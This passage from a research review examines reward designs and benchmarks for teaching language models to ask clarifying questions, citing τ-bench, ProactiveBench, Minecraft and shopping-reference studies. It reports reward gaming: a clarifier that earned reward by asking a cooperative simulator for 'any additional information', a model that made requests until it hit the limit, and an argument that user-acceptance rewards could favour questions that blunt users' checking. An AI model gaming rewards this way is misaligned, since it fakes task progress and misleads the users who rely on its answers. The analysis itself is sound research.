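Other researchers have built rewards from the same idea, that a good question obtains information the model lacks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a reply shifts belief towards the user's true goal. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards any question that would uncover a hidden fact. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) rewards the share of hidden details that end up in the final result. All three rewards, like CIGAsk's, use information the model would not have in real use.

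| Method | Whose belief the reward measures | Privileged information in the reward | How a model could earn it without representing its own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (CIGAsk) | A frozen copy of the starting model | The correct answer and a human ambiguity label | Predict the label from wording, then ask a stock question |
| Deng and colleagues | The model that asks, but not the agent that acts | The full text of the user's goal | Ask for details that this kind of task always needs |
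| Huang and colleagues | Nobody's | The hidden sentences | Ask broad questions |
| Pranav and colleagues | Nobody's | The list of hidden details | Work through a checklist |

### Rewarding a change in the model's own belief

Deng and colleagues worked with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses the software of a shop or an airline. They added a separate model, the clarifier, which can put a question to the user after each of the agent's actions. The clarifier was Qwen3-1.7B, and it trained on 2,676 points from shop conversations. Its reward for a question is

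reward = average log-probability per token of the user's goal, with the question and reply − the same average without them

These probabilities come from the clarifier, the model that asks the questions, so the reward measures a change in that model's own belief. In one conversation, the user wants to exchange shoes and pay with a particular gift card. The average log-probability per token of this goal starts at −3.26. Asking the user to confirm the exchange lowers it to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking for the payment method instead raises it to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, because the reply contains the gift card's number. This raises the typical probability per token from about 3.8% to 7.3%.

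The clarifier's reward for asking nothing is exactly zero, so asking raises its expected reward only if the expected gain is positive. CIGAsk uses information gain only to compare questions with each other. Here, information gain also determines whether asking is better than not asking, so the clarifier can learn when to ask without human labels. After training, it asked 1.3 times per task instead of 4.2. CIGAsk's use of labels to train when to ask and information gain to train what to ask may therefore result from how it combines its rewards. Deng and colleagues didn't measure a selectivity gap, so it is unclear whether the questions the clarifier stopped asking were the needless ones.

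The clarifier also trained successfully while scoring its own questions, whereas CIGAsk did not. Their tasks and models differ too much to say why, but freezing the scorer is evidently not always necessary.

In an early attempt, the clarifier learned to earn this reward without knowing what information it lacked. The standard simulated user in τ-bench is cooperative and responds to questions such as "Is there any additional information?" by revealing the next part of its goal. The clarifier soon asked little else. The answers moved its belief much closer to the true goal, which earned the reward, but the simulated user was choosing what information to provide. Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter simulator that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

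Even with the stricter simulator, a clarifier could do well by learning that exchanges usually need a payment method, without estimating what this particular user wants. The airline booking tasks are a partial check, because the clarifier had trained only on shop conversations. On those 50 tasks, success rose from 14.3% without a clarifier to 17.3% with the trained one, a difference of one or two tasks. On the 115 shop tasks, it rose from 16.5% to 18.3%, or about two tasks. The agent had little room to improve, since it succeeded on only 18% of tasks on average even when the user stated everything at the start. Across five different agents, the average gain over no clarifier was 3.7 points.

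Deng and colleagues also trained a version on the probability after the reply, without subtracting the probability before the question. Average success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%, which they take as evidence for the information-gain form. But the probability before the question is the same for every candidate at a given point in a conversation, so subtracting it can't change which question scores best. The drop more likely comes from how that version scored staying silent, or from chance.

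### Computing doubt before asking

In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the information-gain reward for choosing what to ask but took the decision about when to ask out of training. A frozen model proposes five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the probability of each possible next action under each interpretation. The program then splits the total uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

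- disagreement between interpretations = entropy of the averaged action probabilities − average entropy within each interpretation
- remaining uncertainty = average entropy within each interpretation

Suppose there are two equally likely interpretations, each pointing with certainty to a different action. The disagreement is 0.69 nats and the remaining uncertainty is zero, so the system asks the user. If both interpretations leave the same two actions equally likely, the disagreement is zero and the remaining uncertainty is 0.69 nats, so the system uses its tools to look for facts. The calculation separates intent uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty, which a single probability for the answer cannot do. The system asks when the disagreement exceeds 0.25, a threshold that Li, Zhang and colleagues set with 240 labelled examples.

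The separation matters in this setting because users can rarely supply the missing information. Li, Zhang and colleagues classified 19,022 points in τ-bench conversations and found that 89.1% involved missing information about the world and 10.9% missing information about the user's wishes. Their system succeeded on 28.2% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for the agent alone and 22.9% for the agent with Deng and colleagues' clarifier. When they replaced the calculation with a prompt telling a model to choose for itself, it succeeded on 25.8%. That difference is about five tasks out of 165, so the evidence that the calculation helps is modest. By design, though, the system's questions to the user depend on an explicit estimate of what the user wants, as in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system.

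### Rewarding the discovery of hidden facts

Huang and colleagues used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields. The model is given the objective and the input, such as a curriculum for a lesson plan, but not the recommended procedure or the required format. A simulated user receives each question and the hidden text, then lists the sentences it would cite in a reply. The reward for the question is 1 if the list contains at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise.

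This reward involves no probabilities, so a question whose reply the model could easily have guessed earns as much as one that resolves a real doubt. A question that uncovers one sentence also earns as much as one that uncovers ten. As Huang and colleagues define the reward, a sentence stays on the hidden list after the user reveals it, so repeating a successful question would earn another point. Because every task has hidden text and the model can ask up to five questions, training gives the model no reason to learn when a request is already complete.

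The trained model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, obtained useful information. With its questions and the user's replies, GPT-4o wrote texts that met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% when the untrained model asked the questions. But the trained model's questions are sometimes strange. For a plan to teach maths to seven-year-olds, o3-mini asked which topics the user wanted to cover, while the trained model asked "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the pupils. This question asks the user to do the assistant's job, and it is broad enough to relate to some hidden sentence in almost any teaching task.

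Huang and colleagues told annotators to judge how inspiring each question would be in a brainstorming session, and to prefer questions that provoke thought over ones that clarify surface details. The annotators preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of 30 comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. This is evidence that the trained model's questions are useful for prompting ideas, but not that they are good clarifying questions.

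### Rewarding recovered details

Pranav and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each one into separate details and hid between 1 and 15 of them. The model, Qwen3-8B, receives a short request based on the remaining details, questions a simulated user and writes a full description for an image generator. Another model judges which hidden details the description contains:

recovered utility = hidden details in the final description ÷ all hidden details

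The formula doesn't include the model's beliefs, but the reward still gives the model some reason to know what it doesn't know. A correct guess counts as much as an answer from the user, and the number of questions is limited. A model that can tell which details it would guess correctly can save its questions for the others. But a model could also do well by always asking about colours, positions, background and lighting.

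Training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2% when the user answered every question. When the models had to write the description without asking anything, the original model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%. The improvement therefore came from the questions and replies, not from better guessing.

Pranav and colleagues trained another version with an impatient user, who stops answering after a random number of questions. If the model may ask ten questions, the chance that the user stops by the fifth is (5/10)^1.5, or 35%. This should teach a model to ask the most valuable questions first. But when tested with impatient users, the version trained with them recovered 65.9% of details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users, possibly because the reward counted every hidden detail equally, which left little to prioritise.

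During training, both versions had to ask exactly as many questions as there were hidden details, unless the user stopped first, so they were never rewarded for judging whether another question was worthwhile. When Pranav and colleagues let them choose how many to ask, they usually stopped too early, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points. They still asked more than the original model, which rarely asked when it had the choice.

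The study also included 76 people, who described a photograph they could see and then answered a model's questions. The model always had another question ready, up to a limit of 15, so the people decided when to stop. They answered 2.8 questions per image from the trained model and 4.9 from the original, and their final descriptions and images were closer to the photograph with the trained model. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, so people may have answered fewer partly because the questions asked about several things at once.

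## Questions asked for reasons other than doubt

Besides rewarding questions, a developer can write rules for when a model should ask, then train or prompt the model to follow them. A model that has learned such rules may ask at the right moments without having any estimate of what the user wants.

### Developers' written rules

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* outlines the first version, which listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behaviour. According to the newsletter writer thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the advice to state assumptions and ask when appropriate was only a guideline in the February 2025 version. Guidelines are the document's weakest rules, and context alone can override them. For the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant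 that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate".

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model should understand what people want and use judgement when that understanding is incomplete. For example, when it helps someone compare job offers, it may rely on the person's earlier stated preference for predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and easy to correct. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* adds that the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. OpenAI says its current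 models don't yet fully behave this way. As noted above, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

These rules make asking depend on ambiguity, so a model would need to recognise ambiguity to follow them perfectly. But a model that learns a rule from examples can pick up whatever the examples have in common. Suppose the training examples for asking include "clean up my desktop", "tidy my inbox" and "get rid of the duplicates". All three are ambiguous and could lead to deleted files. A model that learned to ask before deleting anything would ask more often when requests were ambiguous and when mistakes would be serious. It would seem sensitive to both doubt and stakes, but the doubt came from the developer, who considered where users differ when writing the examples.

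The imitation would fail on other requests. If a user said "Delete every file on my desktop, I have a backup", this model would ask a question even though almost nothing is unclear. If a user said "Put my desktop files in order", the model would pick an order without asking, even though the user could mean by name, by date or by project.

The job-offer example also makes the absence of a question harder to interpret, because a model that follows the example can state an assumption when it is unsure what the user wants. If OpenAI trains future models on such examples, they may ask less often than earlier models while being just as uncertain.

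### What a hint in the prompt changes

Inviting Tao and colleagues' search agents to ask questions nearly doubled the number they asked. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a hint when the model can't answer without help. The researchers showed 22 models pictures that hid what the question was about, such as an object behind some blocks. The model chose from a list of four possible answers, an option to say it didn't know, and one or more requests, such as asking for the blocks to be moved to the left. A valid request brought up the next picture in a sequence, which was usually clearer.

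These requests address knowledge uncertainty that the user can resolve, so they aren't clarifying questions in the strict sense. The model still faces the same choice between guessing and getting help.

Without hints, the models reached the right answer 17.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% when they saw the clear picture from the start. De Min and colleagues then added a hint suited to each task, such as "rotating the object could provide a more informative view". The models made an average of 1.9 more requests per task, but their accuracy rose only to 25.8%, which is no better than chance. In 16% of cases, the model kept making requests until it reached the limit. Some models did this even after seeing a clear picture of the object.

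Earlier requests had a similar effect. When the models could see the conversation so far, requests rose from 0.5 to 1.8 per task and accuracy fell. A model that asks because it is unsure should stop once it is no longer unsure, but these models seem to have repeated the earlier requests.

De Min and colleagues also replaced the valid requests with useless ones, such as "rewind the video" when the picture was a drawing. Three of the six models tested then chose requests 60% to 90% less often. The other three still chose them, and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna did so more often (49% of the time, up from 37%). De Min and colleagues conclude that these three models avoid saying "I don't know" and do not really understand what would help. The models may still have been unsure what the drawing showed, but their requests did not indicate what information they lacked.

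### When a request pays as much as an answer

De Min and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach two models when to ask for help. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a valid request earned 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and anything else earned 0. The models were trained only on sketches and cropped photographs, so the other five kinds of task were new to them. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results on ChangeIt, a set of video questions it had not been trained on.

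| Reward for a request | A request pays more while p is below | Accuracy (%) | Requests per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 52.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 55.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 18.6 |

The second column applies the threshold from the first section, with p now the probability that the model's best answer is correct. A valid request that earns r scores 1 − r less than a correct answer, so the threshold is r. Training covered a single step, so a request earned r immediately, whether or not it led to a correct answer later.

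With r at 0.75, a model that is 90% sure earns 0.9 by answering and 0.75 by making a request, so it should answer. With r at 1, the same model earns 1 by making a request, and answering would be equally good only if it were completely certain. After the next picture, the model faces the same choice and makes another request. In the test, however, requests earn nothing by themselves, and a model that never answers gets the question wrong.

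The 5.4% figure applies to this model on this test set, but The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* gives it without that qualification. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, was also trained with equal rewards, but it made 3.7 requests per task, and its average accuracy across all seven test sets rose from 4.5% to 40.7%. The training algorithm may explain why it didn't collapse. GRPO compares eight attempts at the same picture. When the model always gets a picture right, answers and requests both receive a reward of 1, so training favours neither. The model's behaviour on easy pictures may therefore depend on how it behaved before training.

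With the lower rewards, the best strategy does depend on the model's own chance of being right, and nobody had to label which pictures were unclear. Qwen's average accuracy rose from 11.0% to 37.4% or 38.6%, with about one request per task, which is some evidence that the model learned to ask when it was unsure. It did much worse with objects hidden behind blocks, where the first picture shows nothing of the object and a request is always the right choice. The version trained with a reward of 0.75 averaged 0.2 requests on this task, so in at least three quarters of cases it guessed or gave up without asking.

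### How questions affect the people who answer them

If a model's reward comes from users, their reaction to clarifying questions also matters. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people each worked with an assistant on three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before answering, and answered the rest immediately.

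The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, each with three paragraphs on different parts of the decision. Each person saw three answers, and two of them contained one planted mistake each, which broke a requirement that stayed visible on the screen. For example, one requirement was that the lock be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves, and the faulty answer respected that preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

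| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |
| Named the mistake in a faulty answer (%) | 38 | 30 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

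People who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time on its final answer and accepted it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The difference between the groups in how often they named the mistake could easily be due to chance. Their ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly either, although 81% of those who were asked questions agreed that this made them trust the final answer more.

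When the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, people accepted the whole answer 60% of the time and named the mistake 23% of the time. When it was in a part the assistant had not asked about, those rates were 43% and 37%, close to the rates in the group that got no questions. So the questions seem to have made people less likely to catch mistakes mainly on the topics the questions covered, perhaps because people considered those topics settled.

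Zheng and colleagues point out another explanation. After a question, the answer followed the preference the person had just given. For topics without a question, a program picked a preference at random. People may have accepted the answers that followed a question more readily because those answers suited them better, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of being asked.

Zheng and colleagues did not train a model, but their figures give some indication of what a model might learn from user ratings. Suppose the reward is 1 if the user accepts the answer unchanged and 0 otherwise. Without questions, correcting the mistake raises the average reward by 0.22, from 0.39 to 0.61. Asking two questions and leaving the mistake in place raises it by 0.13, from 0.39 to 0.52. The questions therefore raise the reward by more than half as much as the correction does. Some of that gain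 is deserved, since the answers fit people's preferences better. But this kind of reward would also reinforce asking about whichever part of the answer is most likely to be wrong, because users are less likely to object to mistakes in a part they were asked about.

A question can look like an unfinished answer when users rate single replies, but when they rate the whole conversation, it can earn credit for making them feel understood. CollabLLM's interactivity score explicitly rewards engagement, and satisfaction ratings could reward it without the developer noticing. It is unclear how strong the effect would be in practice. The decisions in the study were hypothetical, and the researchers had selected questions about real preferences, which participants rated as useful (about 8 out of 10). Users would probably be less pleased by questions with no purpose.

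### Asking where people would not

If models ask by copying human conversations, they should ask in roughly the places where people do. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, tested this with recorded conversations from a building game in Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see the target structure but can't build, and types instructions for the other player, the builder. In 100 of the conversations, experts had marked phrases that could refer to more than one thing, including 16 that concerned objects in the game. One instruction was to put a tower "on top of the red end" of a structure, which could have meant either of two ends.

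The human builders asked about none of these 16 ambiguous phrases. They guessed, and often checked afterwards with "like that?". Most of the 182 clarifying questions they asked in these conversations were about details the architect had left out, such as the colour of the blocks or the direction of a row. Many of the other ambiguous phrases were harmless. If the architect writes "that is great", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" refers to.

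Madge and colleagues gave several language models the same conversations up to the relevant point. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters asked about 5 of the 16 ambiguous phrases, DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion asked about 3, and Llama 2 with 13 billion asked about none. Llama 2 asked about 1 when the prompt included "Think step by step", and about 3 when it included a worked example. They take this as a sign that reasoning helps models ask relevant questions. But the numbers are very small, and one person judged which questions were relevant. The worked example also ends with a question about which of three blue blocks the architect meant, so the model may have copied it.

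The comparison with people is less fair because the models' builder prompt included a rule that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear or ambiguous. The human players had no such rule. The models also asked questions often. Llama 3.3 asked 383 in total, and the corpus has 440 marked points where a question might be expected. If the model replied once at each point, it asked a question at about 87% of them, but it addressed the ambiguity in only 31% of the 16 cases. It seems to have asked more because the prompt told it to than because it doubted particular phrases.

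A model may have good reasons to ask where a person wouldn't, so a difference from human practice isn't necessarily a fault. The human builder sees the structure from a particular angle and can often tell which end the architect has in mind. The models received a list of coordinates, and Madge and colleagues say it was hard to give them a sense of perspective. With less shared context, a phrase that is clear to a person can leave a model with two equally likely readings.

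Wrong guesses are also easier for people to fix in this game, because a builder can place a block, wait for the architect's reaction and move the block a few seconds later. The models in this test had one reply and no chance to correct it. Human guesses still sometimes went badly. When an architect wrote "now the same thing on the other side", the human builder went ahead without asking and later had to make extensive revisions. A model asked whether this meant a mirror image, which would have been a good question for the human to ask too.

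If the models ask about such phrases because they lack context, they should ask less once they can see the structure as the builder does, and once they can correct a wrong guess. Madge and colleagues did not test this. Fewer questions would not be enough to confirm the explanation, because extra context can also suggest that a request is answerable, as Su and Cardie suspected of retrieved passages. The test would also need cases where two red ends are still visible in the added view, and the models should keep asking in those cases.

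## Tests that vary the ambiguity and hold the wording steady

Madge and colleagues couldn't tell whether models asked about phrases like "the red end" because of the wording or because they couldn't see the structure. Comparing a shop with five jackets to a shop with one, as in the first section, can separate such explanations because the request stays the same while the number of things it could refer to changes. An experimenter can also hold both the request and that number steady and vary how burdensome a question is for the user.

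A weakness of this design is that the text used to convey the change to the model, usually elsewhere in the prompt, can itself act as a cue. For example, the model could be responding to the length of a list of jackets. A careful test therefore also varies where the information appears, such as in a list, a picture or something the customer said earlier.

### How people respond to doubt and stakes

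Tsvilodub and colleagues tested their expected-regret model on people in two experiments of this kind. In the first, 125 people read short scenes, such as one where a customer in a bar asks "What drinks do you have?" The researchers kept the question the same and changed the background. In some versions, customers were equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, while in others one of the two was almost certain. The bar had either four drinks or eight. Participants could list everything, list only the cocktails, list only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer was looking for.

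In the model, a short list of the right kind of drink is worth 1 and a short list of the wrong kind is worth 0. Listing everything always loses a little, δ, because it takes effort. Naming only the likelier kind loses 1 with probability ε, the chance that the customer wants the other kind. The expected regret of the best reply is therefore whichever is smaller, ε or δ. The model turns this into a probability of asking:

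P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

The parameter c is the regret at which the probability of asking is 50%, and τ sets how sharply that probability changes around c. The participants' choices were best fit by τ = 3.6 and c = 0.18. In that fit, δ averaged 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four, while ε averaged 0.49 when customers might want either kind and 0.17 when one kind was much likelier. Putting these averages into the formula gives approximate ask rates.

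| What customers want | Eight drinks (%) | Four drinks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind, equally likely | 62 | 44 |
| Almost certainly one kind | 49 | 44 |

How often participants asked was consistent with the fitted model. With eight drinks, people asked more often when they didn't know which kind the customer wanted. With four, the experiment found no clear difference in how often people asked, but those who were unsure listed everything more often. Under the formula, when the penalty for listing everything is only 0.11, doing so is the best reply whether or not the customer's taste is clear, so extra doubt adds no regret.

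Versions of the model that left out either the doubt or the effort fitted the data worse. Even the full model didn't predict that people with no reason to prefer either short list tended to choose the kind of drink the scene had mentioned last. People react to irrelevant cues too, so a language model can do the same and still match them.

The second experiment used instructions, such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. The possible mistakes were minor in some scenes, like opening the wrong cabinet, and serious in others, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The analysis covers 118 people, who rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to react in each of several ways.

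Introducing uncertainty raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points, but adding more, such as a third cabinet, didn't raise it further. The change was much smaller for an unhelpful question, "Why should I do that?", so uncertainty didn't just make people ask more questions of every kind. Making mistakes more expensive raised the rating for a clarifying question by 4.5 points.

This pattern is cruder than the decision rule, which multiplies doubt by stakes, so that doubt should matter more when mistakes are serious. Going from no doubt to some doubt added 21.2 points when mistakes were serious and 18.6 when they were minor, a difference too small to be good evidence for multiplication. A model that asks when two possibilities are open, and slightly more often when mistakes are serious, would behave much like these participants. Tsvilodub and colleagues also point out that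 they didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask, so their results give no human benchmark for a model that learns its user is busy.

### Comparing questions with a model's own uncertainty

In natural conversation people are less consistent. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024) examines a drawing game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another reconstructs it. In 2,274 cases, the opening instruction mentioned an object without giving its size. The drawer replied with a question in 23% of these cases, and 27% of those questions concerned size, so drawers asked about the missing size about 6% of the time. When the location was missing, they asked about it about 24% of the time. Some who didn't ask may have guessed, and others may have expected the information to come later.

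Testoni and Fernández also used a small neural network, far simpler than a current language model, as the drawer. They measured its uncertainty about an object's size as the entropy of its probabilities for small, medium and large. This uncertainty hardly predicted when the human players asked clarifying questions. Average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the right cases first, was 0.19, compared with 0.14 for random guesses.

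They then wrote a program that asked about size whenever the entropy passed a threshold. With the lowest threshold, the network got 87.3% of sizes right, compared with 76.9% when it never asked. It got 77.3% right when the questions came at the turns where people had asked about size, and 80.1% when another network, trained on human questions, chose the turns. The entropy rule could ask more questions than the trained network, but it also did better when both asked equally often. Human questions are therefore a poor guide to when a model should ask, since the model may be unsure about different things, and a test of uncertainty-driven asking has to measure the model's own uncertainty.

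Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, used this kind of test on three models that can read images. Each round showed three grids of nine coloured squares and a description that a human player had written for one of them, such as "Bottom left is bright pink." The model had to choose the grid that the player had described. The grids had very different colours in easy rounds and looked alike in hard ones.

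The researchers first had each model answer five times without the option to ask a question. They measured each model's confidence as the share of its answers that matched the most common one. In a separate run, they told the model in the prompt that it must ask a clarifying question if it was uncertain. The table covers the 481 rounds for which all three models gave usable results.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
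|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in easy rounds (%) | 6 | 26 | 0 |
| Asks in medium rounds (%) | 17 | 23 | 0 |
| Asks in hard rounds (%) | 17 | 24 | 0 |
| Confidence in all rounds (%) | 99 | 91 | 88 |
| Confidence in rounds where it later asked (%) | 96 | 87 | – |
| Accuracy in all rounds (%) | 91 | 77 | 53 |
| Accuracy in rounds where it later asked (%) | 71 | 78 | – |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model asked about as often in easy rounds as in hard ones. In these rounds, it would have been right just as often where it asked as where it didn't. On the full dataset, though, its accuracy was 63% where it asked and 71% overall. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the problem. Many were like "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", which doesn't identify what was unclear. The smaller Qwen model never asked, even though it chose the wrong grid almost half the time.

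GPT-5-mini's questions were better targeted. It asked nearly three times as often in medium and hard rounds as in easy ones. Without the option to ask, it had been less accurate in the rounds where it later asked than it was overall. Yet its measured confidence in those rounds was 96%, so all five answers agreed in at least roughly four fifths of them.

One reason may be that five answers measure doubt only roughly. A model that picked a grid at random each time would still have an average confidence of 56%, because the measure always uses the most common answer. A model that rates one grid as a slightly better fit than another may name that grid every time. For the larger Qwen model, Ali and colleagues repeated the analysis using its probabilities for the three possible answers. Average confidence fell to 84%, and to 77% in the rounds where it asked, so the link between doubt and asking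 was still weak.

GPT-5-mini may also have reacted to the wording of the descriptions. It asked about "bottom right is grey not the bluish not the greenish", pointing out that none of the squares looked plainly grey. The question was sensible, but unusual colour words could both prompt a question and make mistakes more likely. The experiment can't rule this out because the descriptions differed from round to round. A better version would reuse one description and change only the other two grids, so that the description fits one grid in some rounds and two in others.

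### A shop where the number of candidates varies

Khebour and Krishnaswamy used written lists instead of pictures. They took shopping conversations from an existing dataset and stopped each one where the customer refers to an object. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, receives the conversation and a list of the objects the customer could mean, with details such as brand, price, size and position in the shop. It can name an object or ask about one attribute, up to three times. A program given the right object answers each question truthfully. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 list a single object and need no question, and the other 782 list at least two.

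The researchers tested the untrained model with several prompts. They also fine-tuned it to imitate an oracle, a program that knows the right object and always asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates. The table counts every reply that the game treated as a question, whether or not it was a clarifying one.

| Version | Asks on ambiguous episodes (%) | Asks on clear episodes (%) | Gap (points) | Average reward |
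|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told only to respond to the customer | 26.1 | 51.9 | −25.8 | 0.486 |
| Untrained, told never to ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.584 |
| Untrained, told to reason about ambiguity first | 83.5 | 78.6 | 4.9 | 0.518 |
| Untrained, with a program that asks when confidence is below 0.6 | 59.8 | 0 | 59.8 | 0.646 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate the oracle | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.938 |

Without instructions, the model seems to ask more questions in clear episodes than in ambiguous ones, but hardly any of its questions were clarifying questions. In a separate set of 960 episodes used during development, 368 of its first replies counted as questions. At least 234 of these were offers or follow-ups, such as "Is there anything else you need help with?", and only 6 asked which object the customer meant, so its true ask rate was below 1%. It may have made more offers in clear episodes because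 it could handle the request and then offer more help.

The list doesn't make the task trivial for an untrained model. When prompted to reason about whether the request was ambiguous among the listed objects, the model had a gap of only 5 points, even though the list showed whether there was one object or several. The confidence rule did much better, partly because the program divided the model's confidence among the listed objects, so a single listed object always got 100% and never led to a question.

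The fine-tuned model's perfect gap is less impressive than it looks, because the model could have learned just to check the length of the list. It also needed only 150 episodes of fine-tuning to decide almost perfectly whether to ask.

Episodes that need more than one question are a harder test. The list in the prompt never changes, so the fine-tuned model has to work out from the replies which objects are still possible. It stopped after the right number of questions in 89.1% of the 184 episodes that needed two, and in 66.7% of the 48 that needed three or more. This is better evidence that the model learned to track what the customer might mean. But episodes that need more questions also tend to have longer lists, so list length may have helped. An experimenter could check this by keeping the list and the first question the same and changing only the reply, so that it leaves one possible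 object in one version and two in the other.

Further training with reinforcement learning didn't improve the fine-tuned model. With GRPO, the share of two-question episodes in which the model stopped correctly fell to 70% on average. In one of the five training runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes, then answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed more. Its average reward was still 0.881, because few episodes needed a second question.

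### What BACE's decisions depend on

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then separated the decision to ask from the writing of the question. Their method, BACE (Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking), works in four steps at each turn:

1. A program removes every object that the customer's replies have ruled out. The objects that remain are the belief.
2. The fine-tuned model, which no longer changes, writes one possible question and one possible answer.
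3. A separate chooser estimates the reward of each. Its inputs include the number of remaining objects, the number of questions already asked and how far the proposed question would narrow the choice.
4. The system uses whichever option has the higher estimate.

Reinforcement learning trains only the chooser. After training, over 99% of its decisions followed a single rule, to ask while more than one candidate remains. Choosers from the five training runs made the same decisions in all but 2 of the 2,483 test episodes. BACE's average reward was 0.940, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's. Compared with that model, BACE stopped at the right time slightly less often in episodes needing two questions (85.3%) and more often in those needing three or more (83.3%).

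The researchers also changed the belief while keeping the conversation and the two proposed replies the same. They examined 690 decisions, including 272 where only one object was left. When they calculated the chooser's inputs as if the replies had ruled nothing out, 220 decisions changed. In 218 of these, only one object was left and the chooser now asked a needless question. The prompt also had a line naming the remaining objects, but removing that line or listing every object in it changed no decisions.

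In BACE, changing the estimate changes whether the system asks, even when the customer's words stay the same. The ambiguity probes lack this kind of causal evidence. But hand-written code supplies the estimate, and training only taught the chooser to use it. Giving the chooser the same information as text had no effect on its decision. Because BACE was built to ask based on uncertainty, it can't show that ordinary training produces such an estimate inside a language model.

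A model can also be right to ask a question but ask one that isn't useful. In one episode with 39 candidate objects, a customer asked, "How much does that one over there cost?" BACE asked whether the object was on the left or right, then top or bottom, then left or right again. Ten objects were still possible when it had to answer, and it chose the wrong one. The fine-tuned model asked about customer reviews and available sizes, and found the right object.

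The most informative comparison, which the test episodes lack, would pair two episodes with the same customer wording, one listing several objects and the other only one. This would directly test how the model responds to ambiguity. Khebour and Krishnaswamy kept a customer's exact words and shortened the list in some training episodes, but they always left at least two objects. It would also help to test long lists where the earlier conversation makes clear which object the customer means, because a model that relies only on the list would produce an unnecessary question. The training data has five episodes of this second kind, and the test data has none.

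The game also doesn't test whether a model considers the size of the penalty for asking. The penalty was always 0.1, and with two equally likely objects, asking is better than guessing whenever the penalty is below 1. A model could therefore learn when to ask without weighing the penalty.

### Removed details and stated costs

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer jobs in *LHAW*. They had a language model delete details from complete instructions for office tasks, code repair and other work with software tools. For example, an instruction to make a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue became an instruction to change their colour. The agents could use a tool to question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

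Deleting a detail from an instruction changes its wording as well as its ambiguity. Pu and colleagues did not report how often agents asked questions when the instructions were complete, so their results give no selectivity gap. But they did sort the shortened instructions by how agents performed on them. Agents always failed without the detail in "outcome-critical" cases and reliably worked it out in "benign" ones. Both kinds of instruction are missing a detail, so comparing how often agents ask in each case shows whether they ask because a detail is missing or because the omission leaves real doubt.

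On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of trials when the missing detail was critical and in 58% when it was benign. When a prompt made it plan first, it asked more often in benign trials (88%) than in critical ones (77%). These differences are rough, because there were only 15 benign instructions and the overall ask rate for the same model and tasks is 87% in one table and 73% in another. Still, GPT-5.2 asked in most trials where it could probably have inferred what the user wanted. Planning may make the agent notice every missing detail, including those that don't matter.

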